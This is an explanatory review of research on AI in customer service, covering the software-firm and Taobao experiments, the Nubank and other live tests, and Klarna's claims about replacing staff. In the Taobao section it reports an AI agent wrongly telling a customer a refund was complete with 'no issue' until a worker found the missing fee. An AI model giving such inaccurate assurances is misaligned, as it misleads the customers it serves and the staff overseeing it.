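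The simulated firms are also much tidier than real ones. Shi and colleagues generated the bank's documents from a single structured list so they wouldn't contradict each other by accident. Real companies have old policies that nobody deleted, and records that are wrong because someone forgot to scan a parcel. The complaints in Ng and colleagues' test don't involve any working company systems.

Ng and colleagues gave their simulated customers four styles of communication, and found that AI agents gave in too easily to aggressive customers and failed to take the lead with passive ones. But simulated customers have not spent 20 minutes in a queue, and they lose nothing by waiting. In the banking test, GPT-5.2 took about nine times as long as Claude Opus 4.5 to reach a similar score, and a real caller might have hung up. tau-bench does not count giving up as a separate result, while in the complaint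 study a language model determines when the customer has had enough.

Ng and colleagues also had no scores for support workers on the same complaints, so their results can't show whether a person would have done better. That takes an experiment with real customers, such as the Taobao one in a later section. The tau-bench tests take the firm's policy as given, so an AI agent that perfectly enforces a policy designed to wear customers down gets full marks.

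## AI that helps support workers: a US software firm and Alibaba

In two large field studies with real customers, AI assisted support workers, who still decided what to send. Weak and new workers gained the most, while the best workers gained little or got slightly worse.

### The software firm's gradual rollout

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small US firms. The workers answered technical questions by chat, and about 89% of them were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. A typical chat lasted about 40 minutes, and half of all chats concerned payroll, taxes or account access.

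The tool ran on GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model far weaker than today's models. Its vendor trained it further on the firm's past chats, using labels for whether each problem was solved and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. During chats, the tool showed the worker suggested replies and links to technical documents. It made no suggestions on topics where it had too few examples, and none at all in 30–40% of chats.

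Most of the rollout took place between autumn 2020 and early 2021. People on the same team started at different times because each worker first needed a three-hour training session, only two people at the vendor could run the sessions, and the firm had a limited budget. On average, 5% of a team had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

These delays created a comparison group. Workers with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour and workers who never got it solved 1.7, but that gap overstates the effect, because the first group had already solved 2.0 an hour without the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. In simplified form, they estimated:

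problems solved per hour = worker's usual level + month effect + experience effect + β × access

Access is 1 once a worker has the tool and 0 before that, so β is the tool's effect. The estimate is 0.30 more problems solved an hour, a 15% gain over the starting level of 1.97. Without the terms for the individual worker and their experience, the estimated gain would have been 24%.

Managers chose who went to training first, and they could have favoured people who were about to improve anyway. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each worker's own access date with the date the first person on their team got access, and the gain was larger, at 0.55 problems an hour. A pilot in August 2020 gave the tool to a random half of about 50 workers and showed similar effects. The researchers had no record of who was in the other half, so they compared the pilot group with everyone else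 who lacked the tool.

Nearly all of the gain came from speed. Before the tool, workers handled about 2.4 chats an hour and solved 82% of them, or about 2.0 problems an hour. With it, they finished each chat 3.7 minutes sooner and handled 15% more chats an hour, partly by running more of them at once. The share of chats solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and customers' survey scores did not change.

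### Why novices gained most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked workers by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over the three months before they got the tool. With the tool, the lowest fifth solved 36% more problems an hour. The top fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rate and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Workers in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. New workers who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a level that others took eight to ten months to reach. The 2023 working paper reported slightly different gains of nearly 14% on average and 35% for novices.

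Output rose at every skill level after the tool arrived, so luck doesn't seem to explain the result. Some workers land at the bottom of a ranking like this after a run of bad luck and would recover without any help, but if that were the explanation, the best workers' output should have fallen as the weakest caught up.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the tool passes the habits of good workers to weaker ones. For example, good support workers ask more questions before they offer a solution, which avoids wasting time on the wrong problem. Such habits are hard to turn into written rules, but a model trained on good workers' chats can learn them.

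Two findings fit this account. Weaker workers began to write more like the best ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, while a single worker's messages scored 0.67 from one month to the next. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, cutting chat times by about 14%, compared with 10% for payroll and account questions. Workers had little practice with these rarer problems, but the model had been trained on enough examples.

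During outages, workers who had used the tool for several months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned something. Those who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such improvement. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

The best workers had little to learn from a model that imitated them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that its advice distracted them, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. Top workers followed the advice more and more over time, as others did, even though the quality of their chats had slipped. This could also harm the tool, because it learns from their chats, which would contain fewer new solutions.

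### Customers' mood and staff turnover

Customers became politer. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a language model to score the mood of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, about half a standard deviation. The share of chats in which customers asked for a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6%. The study has no data on how many of these requests led to an escalation.

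Among workers in their first six months, turnover fell by about 10 percentage points from a base of 25%. This result is less certain than the others, because the firm may have given the tool to people it expected to stay. According to industry estimates cited in the study, 60% of contact-centre workers leave each year and each departure costs a US firm $10,000 to $20,000, so the lower turnover would save money if the result holds.

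Workers may have earned more too. Bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical worker's pay, and managers believed the tool helped people reach their targets. But firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them.

### Alibaba's randomised test

The customers in the first study were business owners with long technical problems. Most contacts with a large consumer firm are shorter and more routine, like those on Alibaba's Taobao. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment there with 5,940 support workers, all less than a year into the job. Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, an AI assistant from 23 January to 19 February 2024, and the other 3,045 kept their usual software.

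The workers handled problems with orders, such as refunds, returns and delivery fees, that an older chatbot had failed to settle. The assistant, which used Alibaba's Qwen language models, showed the worker a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution. The worker could send the text with one click, edit it or ignore it.

Access to the assistant cut the time workers took to identify the problem by 7.9% but shortened whole chats by only 1.1%. The average rating rose by 0.04 points out of five. About 38% of chats led to another contact about the same problem within three days, with or without the assistant.

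These effects are small partly because workers used a suggestion in only about a fifth of their chats. To estimate the effect of using the assistant, rather than just having access to it, Ni and colleagues divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access caused. For ratings, that is 0.042 / 0.228, or about 0.18 points for a worker who uses it in every chat. The calculation assumes that the assistant affects only workers who use it. Consistent with this, workers who had access but never used it performed much as before. Even with full use, chats would be only 4% shorter and just as many customers would come back.

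Ni and colleagues attribute the unchanged repeat-contact rate to the firm's rules. The assistant helped workers see the problem sooner and word the reply better, but it gave them no new power to refund or replace anything. Ratings can therefore rise while the same number of problems remain unsolved. Limited authority also constrains the first-line workers in Dukes and Zhu's model.

### Results for each fifth

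Ni and colleagues ranked workers by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the test and split them into fifths. The table shows how often each group used the assistant and the effect of having access to it.

| Workers by earlier rating | Chats where they used a suggestion | Change in rating (out of 5) | Change in chat length | Change in customers returning within three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
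| Lowest fifth | 39% | +0.81 | −5.7% | none |
| Second fifth | 25% | +0.19 | not significant | not significant |
| Middle fifth | 22% | +0.08 | −2.3% | not significant |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Top fifth | 18% | −0.28 | not significant | +0.9 points |

Speed of reply followed the same pattern. If workers used the assistant in every chat, replies would be about 12% faster in the lowest fifth of workers and 9% slower in the top fifth. The share of top workers' customers who came back within ten minutes would rise by 3.5 percentage points. Top workers used it in only 18% of chats, so the actual increase was about 0.6 points. This harm is small, but it affects the workers a firm would least want to make worse.

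The table may exaggerate the differences in ratings. Each worker had only about 37 ratings on average in the weeks used for ranking, and single ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move a worker's average by about 0.3 points. Some people in the lowest fifth would have improved anyway, and some in the top fifth would have slipped. Comparing workers with untreated workers in the same fifth would remove this effect, but the regressions that Ni and colleagues report adjust for each worker and each day and list no separate trend for each fifth. The estimated gain of 0.81 for the lowest fifth is almost the same as the unadjusted rise in that group's ratings, from 2.18 to 2.98. Luck explains the slower replies and quick returns among the top fifth less easily, since Ni and colleagues didn't rank workers on those.

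### Why the assistant might slow strong workers

Taobao workers answer several customers at once, and those in the top fifth spent about 27% more time away from each customer's chat when they used the assistant. Their replies were no slower in the opening stage, where the assistant makes its suggestions, but were 17% slower while they arranged the solution and 19% slower while they confirmed it. Ni and colleagues propose that the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. Strong workers switched between chats more, lost track of conversations, and left customers waiting, and some of those customers got in touch again.

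The researchers also tested other explanations. The top fifth of workers handled much the same mix of problems as the others, and the assistant's diagnoses were about as accurate for them. They used its suggestions less often than the lowest fifth did and spent no longer deciding whether to accept one. They also took no more chats, in total or at once, than top workers without the assistant.

That last finding makes the proposed explanation harder to accept, because it is unclear why people with the same workload would start switching more. The increase in time away is also only weakly significant, and Ni and colleagues describe their evidence only as consistent with disruption. Their top fifth were the best of a group of beginners, who averaged about four months in the job, so the result may not apply to experienced workers.

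### Later studies of assistance

Other studies mostly agree that AI assistance saves time and helps new workers most. *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School, covers a company that turned on AI suggestions for different workers at different times. The study followed 138 workers and more than 250,000 conversations, according to *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a summary by the Harvard Business School AI Institute. Workers replied 22% faster with the suggestions, and Zhang and Narayandas estimated that reply times would fall by about 70% for a brand-new worker.

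Customers with repeat complaints were barely happier, because the cause was usually a problem no reply could fix, such as a recurring delivery fault. Customers who had just come from a failed chatbot sometimes thought a very fast reply meant they were still talking to a machine. In those cases, a slower reply improved their mood.

Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, found that AI assistance at a meal-delivery company improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat, especially newer and weaker ones. It worsened the mood of agents who also worked in other channels, where they apparently noticed its absence.

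Comcast, the US cable and internet company, built a tool that answers workers' questions from its internal documents. *Ask Me Anything* (Rome, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in a month-long trial with hundreds of chat workers, handling time was about 10% shorter when they used the tool than when they used the old search. The figure comes from the company and covers only chats in which the worker looked something up. Comcast then gave the tool to thousands of workers. In a later randomised test, a better search method cut the share of unanswered questions by 12% but did not change handling time or escalations.

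AI can also help train support workers. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* studies a financial services company that used AI feedback on workers' calls to guide their training. Handling time fell by 10%, and by more among newer workers, who put customers on hold less. Customer satisfaction rose slightly.

### Fewer workers for the same number of customers

These results don't show that AI can do the job alone. The software firm's workers followed only 38% of the suggestions they saw, and Taobao's workers used a suggestion in about a fifth of their chats. Many of the unused suggestions may have been good, but nobody tested sending them all to customers. Taobao ran that kind of test six months later, when AI answered customers itself.

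Assistance can still reduce the number of workers a firm needs. If each worker solves 15% more problems an hour, the firm needs 1 / 1.15, or about 87%, of the hours to solve the same number. Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the saving at 12%. At Taobao, where the assistant shortened chats by about 1%, the saving by the same reasoning would be very small. Chat length is only a rough guide to workers' time, but a consumer firm's short, standard chats probably leave less time to save. Taobao chats also include waits for a seller or for approval, which suggested replies cannot shorten.

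Neither study removed staff, so neither can show what happens to quality after a cut. A firm that cut its workforce by the full 12% would use up the gain, and customers would wait about as long as before. Better service could also prompt calls from customers who now avoid the queues, and the firm might then need as many workers as it had.

A firm could make such a cut without dismissing anyone. With 60% of workers leaving each year, or about 5% a month, it could shrink by 12% in less than three months by not replacing them. The effect would then appear as fewer jobs for newcomers, and US payroll data show a similar pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, examined records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 and found no widespread loss of jobs to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about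 11% from November 2022, while in less exposed occupations it grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap came mainly from less hiring.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, last updated in October 2026, shows that the number of customer service representatives has fallen noticeably among people aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and has grown in every older group. So the workers who gain most from AI assistance may be the ones firms now hire least. One possible reason is that when novices learn in two months what used to take eight, firms need fewer of them in training. Another is that AI agents now handle the simple questions that novices used to start on.

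The payroll data can't separate these explanations from one another or from causes unrelated to AI. Some of the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks once Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen account for differences in education. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do the task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it to help them do the task. The data cover only workers in the United States, so they leave out the offshore centres where most of the software firm's support workers worked.

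## Taobao: an experiment in which AI answered customers itself

In August 2024, six months after the test of its AI assistant, Alibaba let an AI agent talk to Taobao's customers directly. It randomly chose which support workers would split their chats with the agent. Wang and colleagues, who include an Alibaba employee, published their analysis in May 2026. The agent finished chats faster and customers came back about as often, but they gave clearly lower ratings.

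### How Taobao ran the test

The AI agent took over some of the chats that Taobao's older chatbot couldn't settle and would have passed to people. Taobao labelled a chat "AI-eligible" if it concerned a standard issue with a set procedure, and "AI-ineligible" otherwise. Of the 680,676 chats in the study, 39,432 (5.8%) were eligible.

The AI agent read the customer's order and earlier chats to identify the problem, asked clarifying questions, and proposed a solution from Taobao's written procedures, which the workers also follow. In one example, a customer had paid 653 yuan and got only 598 back. The AI agent replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. When the customer objected, a worker took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded that too.

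Of the 647 workers in the experiment, 302 had the AI agent from 15 to 31 August. It answered their AI-eligible chats while they supervised. They could watch on a special screen and take over at any moment. Taobao's monitoring programs could also transfer a chat to them. They answered AI-ineligible chats themselves. The other 345 workers, the control group, answered all their chats themselves. Taobao labelled the control group's chats as AI-eligible or AI-ineligible too, so the researchers could compare the same kinds of chat with and without the AI agent.

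Nobody had the AI agent in the first two weeks of August, so Wang and colleagues could use difference-in-differences, as in the study of the software firm. Managers at that firm chose who got AI first, whereas the Taobao groups were assigned at random. The groups started out almost identical, with average ratings of 3.54 and 3.57 out of five and chats of about 480 seconds.

### Faster chats and lower ratings

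With the AI agent, AI-eligible chats were 16.8% shorter. Their average rating fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale, about ten times the gain from access to the AI assistant six months earlier.

The share of customers who came back about the same problem within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points. The rate across Taobao was already 43%. The rise could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five, so the result doesn't rule out a real increase. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

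The chats left to people got slightly better. They were 1.8% shorter, customers rated them 0.091 points higher, and repeat contacts didn't change. Wang and colleagues think the AI agent freed some of the workers' attention. Activity logs support this, as treated workers left AI-ineligible chats for other chats a little less often and spent about six seconds less away from each one.

An extra six seconds per chat is plausible. A Taobao worker handles a little over 40 chats a day and works actively on each for about four minutes. Two or three of those chats are eligible for AI. If the AI agent took them over entirely, it would free around ten minutes a day, or 15 seconds for each remaining chat. It is harder to see how six seconds of extra attention could raise ratings by 0.091 points, and the gain shrinks to 0.058 in the hourly analysis.

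Overall, chats were 3.2% shorter on average, and neither ratings nor repeat contacts changed significantly. These averages don't show the drop in ratings where the AI agent answered customers itself.

### Four ways an AI-handled chat ended

The AI agent finished some chats alone, and workers took over the rest for various reasons. To see how each kind turned out, Wang and colleagues paired 11,069 chats that the AI agent started with chats that control workers handled from start to finish. The paired chats were similar in the type of problem, the worker's past performance, the customer's history, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message was.

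The table shows how the AI agent's chats differed from their human-handled matches. The paper gives the changes in length as 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%, but these are differences in logarithms. Such differences are close to percentages only when they are small, so the table converts them to actual percentages.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI-handled chats | Length | Rating (out of 5) | Customers returning within seven days |
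|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software passed it on because the request was beyond the AI agent (technical escalation) | 44.1% | +21% | no change | no change |
| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated (emotional escalation) | 8.6% | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in before the software did | 12.3% | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
| AI agent finished alone | 35.0% | −48% | −0.858 | no change |

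All the time saved came from chats that the AI agent finished alone. When a worker had to take over, the customer spent longer in the chat than if a person had answered from the start. The worker may still have saved some effort, because after a technical escalation the worker and customer exchanged about 5.4 rounds of messages, compared with 7.2 in an average Taobao chat.

Chats with no human involvement accounted for two thirds of the fall in ratings. This estimate weights the drop for each type of chat by its share of all chats, which gives an average drop of about 0.45 points, close to the 0.412 in the main analysis. Emotional escalations lowered ratings more per chat, but there were few of them.

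The AI agent's containment rate was 35% on the chats Taobao chose for it, so it finished about 2% of all Taobao chats alone. Nearly three quarters of the chats it finished alone were about payments, and another 11% were about promotions such as coupons. Only 3% were about after-sales problems, which made up nearly half of all Taobao chats.

### Why late takeovers failed

Frustrated customers usually reached a worker late in the chat, after six or seven rounds with the AI agent, judging by the paper's averages. That compares with about three rounds before a technical escalation and three or four when a worker stepped in unprompted. Wang and colleagues also used a language model to score the mood of each message, and found that customers' mood had already worsened by the time the software flagged the chat.

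The workers then seem to have tried less hard. After an emotional escalation they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after other kinds. They showed initiative in 44% of these chats, compared with 57% of the others, and scored lower for asking questions and offering solutions. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that effort makes no difference. Lauren Lu, a co-author, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers know how hard it is to turn such a customer around.

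A drop of one message in ten is small, though, and angry customers who answer curtly or leave also give workers fewer chances to write. Pay may matter too. Taobao paid a quality bonus on AI-ineligible chats but apparently paid for AI-eligible ones by number alone, so workers had little financial reason to rescue any of them. This may have lowered effort on all AI-eligible chats, but it can't explain why workers tried less with angry customers in particular.

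A bigger difficulty is that the matching uses only what was known when the chat began. A customer who started calmly and became furious after seven rounds is matched with one who started just as calmly and usually stayed calm. Some of the furious customers would presumably have been furious with a person too, because the procedure gave them an answer they didn't want. The 0.928-point drop therefore combines the harm done by the AI agent with the effect of selecting chats that went badly. Random assignment supports the overall fall of 0.412 points, but not the split into four.

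The same applies to the better results of workers who stepped in early, because they chose which chats to take over. Early handover is sensible advice, but nobody has tested it here. A test would need the software to hand over similar chats at random times.

Wang and colleagues also discuss whether firms should have specialist supervisors. People who only supervised AI agents might catch problems sooner, but they would spend all day with customers the AI had already annoyed and would slowly lose the skills that come from handling ordinary cases. Lu suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for anyone given that job. Taobao's mixed arrangement avoids these drawbacks and produced the small improvement in the chats left to people, but a busy worker may notice too late that a conversation is going badly.

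### Lower ratings without more returns

Customers whose chats the AI agent finished alone were no more likely to contact customer service again than those served by a person, but they rated the service 0.858 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the AI agent probably solved as many problems as the workers did and that customers disliked how it communicated. The AI agent and the workers followed the same procedures, so a customer would usually have got the same refund or refusal from either. Taobao's AI assistant also left repeat contacts unchanged, apparently for the same reason.

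The paper does not directly test communication style, but its example chat makes the idea plausible. After the missing money arrived, the worker called the customer gentle and polite and wished them good health and a lovely day. The AI agent's chats were about half as long as a person's, so they probably had less room for such remarks.

The unchanged rate of repeat contacts could also hide worse service. It counts only the people who try again, and a customer may give up after a pointless conversation with a machine. If the AI agent solved fewer problems and also put more people off returning, the two effects could cancel out. The low ratings would then be the better measure of quality. A survey asking customers a week later whether their problem was solved, as Ofcom does with people who complain, would distinguish between these explanations.

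Ratings are an imperfect measure because few customers leave them, and unhappy customers seem more likely to. Customers rated about 23% of chats in the matched comparison for emotional escalations, against 16% in the matched comparison for chats that the AI agent finished alone. The overall response rate stayed similar for treated and control workers throughout, so a change in who rated is unlikely to explain the whole fall in ratings.

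Customers in technical escalations also started with the AI agent, and waited longer, but their ratings matched those of customers who had a person throughout. This suggests that people don't simply mark down any service that involves a machine. Reaching a person in the end seems to have mattered, at least when the handover came before the customer lost patience. Wang and colleagues don't report whether Taobao told customers that they were talking to a machine. A later section covers how people react when they know or suspect this.

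### How far the result carries

Taobao didn't cut any staff for this experiment. A supervised chat counted towards a worker's load like any other, and the worker earned the same for it whether the AI agent or the worker handled it. During the test, Taobao was therefore paying for the AI agent on top of its usual wages. To save money, a firm would have to remove some of the supervisors, and with them the early takeovers that made up an eighth of the AI agent's chats. The results are for a supervised AI agent, which would probably have done worse without supervision.

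The potential savings were also small. Even if the chats that the AI agent finished alone had needed no supervision, Taobao could have done without people in only about 2% of its chats. Giving the agent harder chats would raise that limit, but it already needed help with two thirds of the chats that Taobao considered easiest to automate.

On the other hand, the results may understate what current AI can do, because Alibaba built the system in May 2024 and AI agents have since improved a lot on tests such as tau-bench. A current model would probably need far fewer technical escalations. It's less clear that better models would close the gap in ratings, since the lower ratings came mostly from customers whose problems the AI agent had handled without help. Lu told Tuck that "we are far from being able to automate customer service completely", a judgement based partly on this 2024 system.

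Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers on 1 September, the day after the experiment ended. The seven-day count of repeat contacts for the final week wasn't complete by then, so the company must have decided without the full results.

### Later tests on real customers

Most firms that have since published live tests compare one AI system with another. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has published the most detail. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports on five AI agents that the bank tested against its earlier automated versions on randomly split traffic. After a chat, Nubank asks customers how likely they are to recommend the service, then subtracts the percentage who give low scores from the percentage who give high ones. Its self-service rate is the share of cases that end without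 a worker, which is close to a containment rate.

| AI agent's job | Change in customer score | Change in self-service rate | Customer score compared with expert workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Explaining products | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |

All figures are in percentage points. Nubank blames the one fall in self-service on temporary failures in calls to the language model.

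The large gains show that results depend heavily on what an AI agent is allowed to do. The first version of the card-delivery agent could only look up help pages or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track the parcel, ask about the customer's building and order a replacement card, so the most common problem no longer needed a handover.

The comparison with expert workers is weaker evidence, because Nubank didn't assign customers to people or AI at random. Workers mostly see customers the AI agent couldn't help, and an AI agent can raise its score by passing on difficult customers, a trade-off that Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The true gap is therefore probably wider than the table shows. It is largest for debt, where the conversation involves both calculation and a customer under strain.

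Newer models have since helped Nubank automate more. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model for its card-management agent. In a live test, the new model, from Alibaba's Qwen family, raised the self-service rate by 8.82 points to the highest level Nubank had seen, with no significant change in customers' scores. Across four versions that the bank had already released, scores from simulated and real conversations rose and fell together, which supports testing on simulated customers.

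ByteDance reports smaller gains from a new training method at Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found in *One Model, Multiple Goals* that the method raised customer satisfaction by 1.12% and cut handovers to workers by 1.83% in a 14-day test. The paper also compares AI with human salespeople, which is rarer. Contact from a salesperson raised the share of users who signed up, and the AI system achieved about 60% of that increase.

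A better AI agent can also send more work to people. K R, Kausikan and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Rule-Based Bots with AI Agents*, studied a business-software company for seven months before and after it replaced its old chatbot with an AI agent. Afterwards, more requests reached support workers, and more of them were troubleshooting. The share that was solved rose once the company had adjusted to the change. These are early findings, and without a comparison group, the rise in requests could reflect more customers or more faults. Still, a firm that had cut staff because it expected fewer requests would have struggled to handle them.

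In *When AI Decides*, Fang, Yuan and Zhang test the kind of AI agent that Dukes and Zhu's model makes interesting, one that can settle a claim on the spot. They randomised nearly a million customers of a large online shopping platform. Some could accept a partial refund, set by AI, and keep the product, while the rest had to post it back for a full refund. The platform paid out more in refunds but spent less on processing returns, and customers with the AI offer bought more afterwards, so profits rose overall. Some customers also began to behave strategically, presumably by claiming refunds they would not otherwise have sought. The firm earned more by making help easier to get, although customers who accepted the offer gave up part of what they were owed to avoid the trouble of a return, as the model predicts.

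An AI agent seems to help most where customers would otherwise get no help. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments at a cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. The effects on sales ranged from nothing to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the firm already did. The largest gain came from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought, where there had been no service before, according to *Selling in the Wild* (2026). Ratings and product returns did not get worse.

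There is less evidence on voice AI, and it is more mixed. Earlier research cited by Wang and colleagues found that voice AI can reduce complaints, but that more callers asked for a person when the system misheard them. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. Those who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, and those hired were just as productive. These results may not carry over to customer service, because interviews are structured and applicants, unlike most customers who call a company, are trying to do well.

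Debt collection is one of the harder kinds of customer service, because the caller wants something the customer would rather not give. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers were much less effective than people at getting borrowers to repay. Switching to human callers six days after the missed payment closed much but not all of the gap. A year later, borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people, and they were more likely to miss later payments. A seven-day count of repeat contacts, like Taobao's, would not capture an effect that lasts that long.

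## Klarna and Salesforce: two firms that said AI had replaced support staff

Taobao kept all its support workers while it tested its AI agent. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Salesforce, an American business software company, announced that their AI agents were already doing the work of hundreds or thousands of people. Almost all the evidence comes from the two companies, and several of their figures contradict one another.

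### What Klarna announced

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, and many customers contact it with simple questions, such as whether a payment has gone through. In February 2024 it published results from the first month of an AI agent built with OpenAI. According to the press release in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the agent handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, and customers were as satisfied with it as with support workers. Chats took under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat contacts fell by 25%. Klarna said the agent was doing the work of 700 full-time workers.

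Klarna also expected to save $40 million that year. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that this was the difference between what the company had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

### The 700 people Klarna did not sack

In the best-known version of the story, Klarna fired 700 support workers, found that AI couldn't do their jobs, and hired them back. This version was still circulating in August 2026, when the Polish telecoms site Telix published *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers") (Chum, 2026).

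Klarna bought customer service from four or five large contractors instead of employing these people itself, its spokeswoman told Gizmodo (*Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*). She said the contractors had more than 650,000 staff between them and moved workers to another client when one needed fewer. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna had needed 3,000 of these workers on average and now needed a little more than 2,000.

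The confusion probably arose because Klarna had, by coincidence, dismissed 700 to 800 of its own employees in 2022, nearly two years before it launched the AI agent. It dismissed them because investors had become less willing to fund it, and Siemiatkowski said that none of them worked in customer service.

Klarna's own workforce shrank again later, mostly because the company stopped replacing people who left. It froze hiring in autumn 2023, and a year later it had 22% fewer employees, according to Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). By May 2025 its workforce had fallen from about 5,000 to almost 3,000. Siemiatkowski said AI was not the only reason, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna CEO*.

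Klarna's claim that no outsourced worker lost a job is harder to check because it depends on what the contractors did. It is plausible, since 700 posts are about 0.1% of the contractors' 650,000 staff and call centres have high turnover. But no contractor has confirmed it, and a centre that worked mainly for Klarna may have had no other work for its staff.

### What "equivalent to 700 workers" measures

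A company gets a figure like this by multiplying the number of chats the AI agent handles by the time a worker would have spent on each, then dividing by the hours one worker has. Klarna has not published its calculation, but its other figures allow a rough estimate. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats take about 420,000 hours. A full-time worker has about 160 hours a month, so the chats would need about 2,600 people handling one at a time. If workers handled three at once, as at Taobao, the number would fall to about 880, and with four at once, to about 660. Klarna's figure of 700 is within this range, but the range is very wide.

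Klarna's conversion of contacts into workers also changed. In mid-2025 Siemiatkowski, quoted by OODA Loop, said that the AI agent was dealing with 1.3 million "errands" a month, which 800 people used to do. That is about 1,600 errands per worker, compared with 3,300 chats per worker in 2024. At the 2024 rate, 1.3 million errands would be the work of only about 400 people. An errand may take several chats, or the AI agent may have moved on to longer problems, but either way the rise from 700 to 800 workers doesn't show that it was handling more contacts.

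The AI agent took two thirds of Klarna's chats, but the company's need for outsourced workers fell by only 23%, or 700 out of 3,000. The agent presumably took the quicker chats, and the remaining workers may also have answered phone calls and emails. On these numbers, a firm that cut staff in proportion to the share of chats its AI handled would have cut nearly three times as many workers as the AI had replaced.

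The figure of 700, like a containment rate, also includes chats that didn't solve the customer's problem.

### What the "reversal" changed

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had put too much weight on cost when organising customer service, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported the remark and Klarna's new recruitment drive, which was meant to ensure that customers could always reach a person.

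At that point the drive consisted of two freelance support workers in a pilot that let people choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Klarna's spokesperson told Ivanova that, apart from these freelancers, the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, and that "we're very much still AI-first".

A Klarna spokeswoman told the trade publication CX Dive that the AI agent was still handling two thirds of customer inquiries. Siemiatkowski later said that the headlines about a retreat were wrong and that Klarna was giving AI more to do. The company was hiring people for the more demanding conversations, which it had previously outsourced. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* described the change as a move from outsourcing to insourcing, perhaps partly to save money.

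Klarna seems unlikely to have started the pilot to save money. The $40 million it expected to save in 2024, divided by 700 workers, is about $57,000 each, or $27 an hour for a 40-hour week. Freelancers on $41 an hour would cost more unless they solved problems faster or worked only at busy times.

It is unclear what "lower quality" referred to. In the same spring, Klarna said in its earnings report that customer satisfaction had not dropped since it introduced the AI agent. Both could be true, because scores for short, easy chats can stay steady while customers with difficult problems get worse service from an overstretched or poorly chosen contractor. Siemiatkowski was talking about investing in human support, so he may have had those customers in mind.

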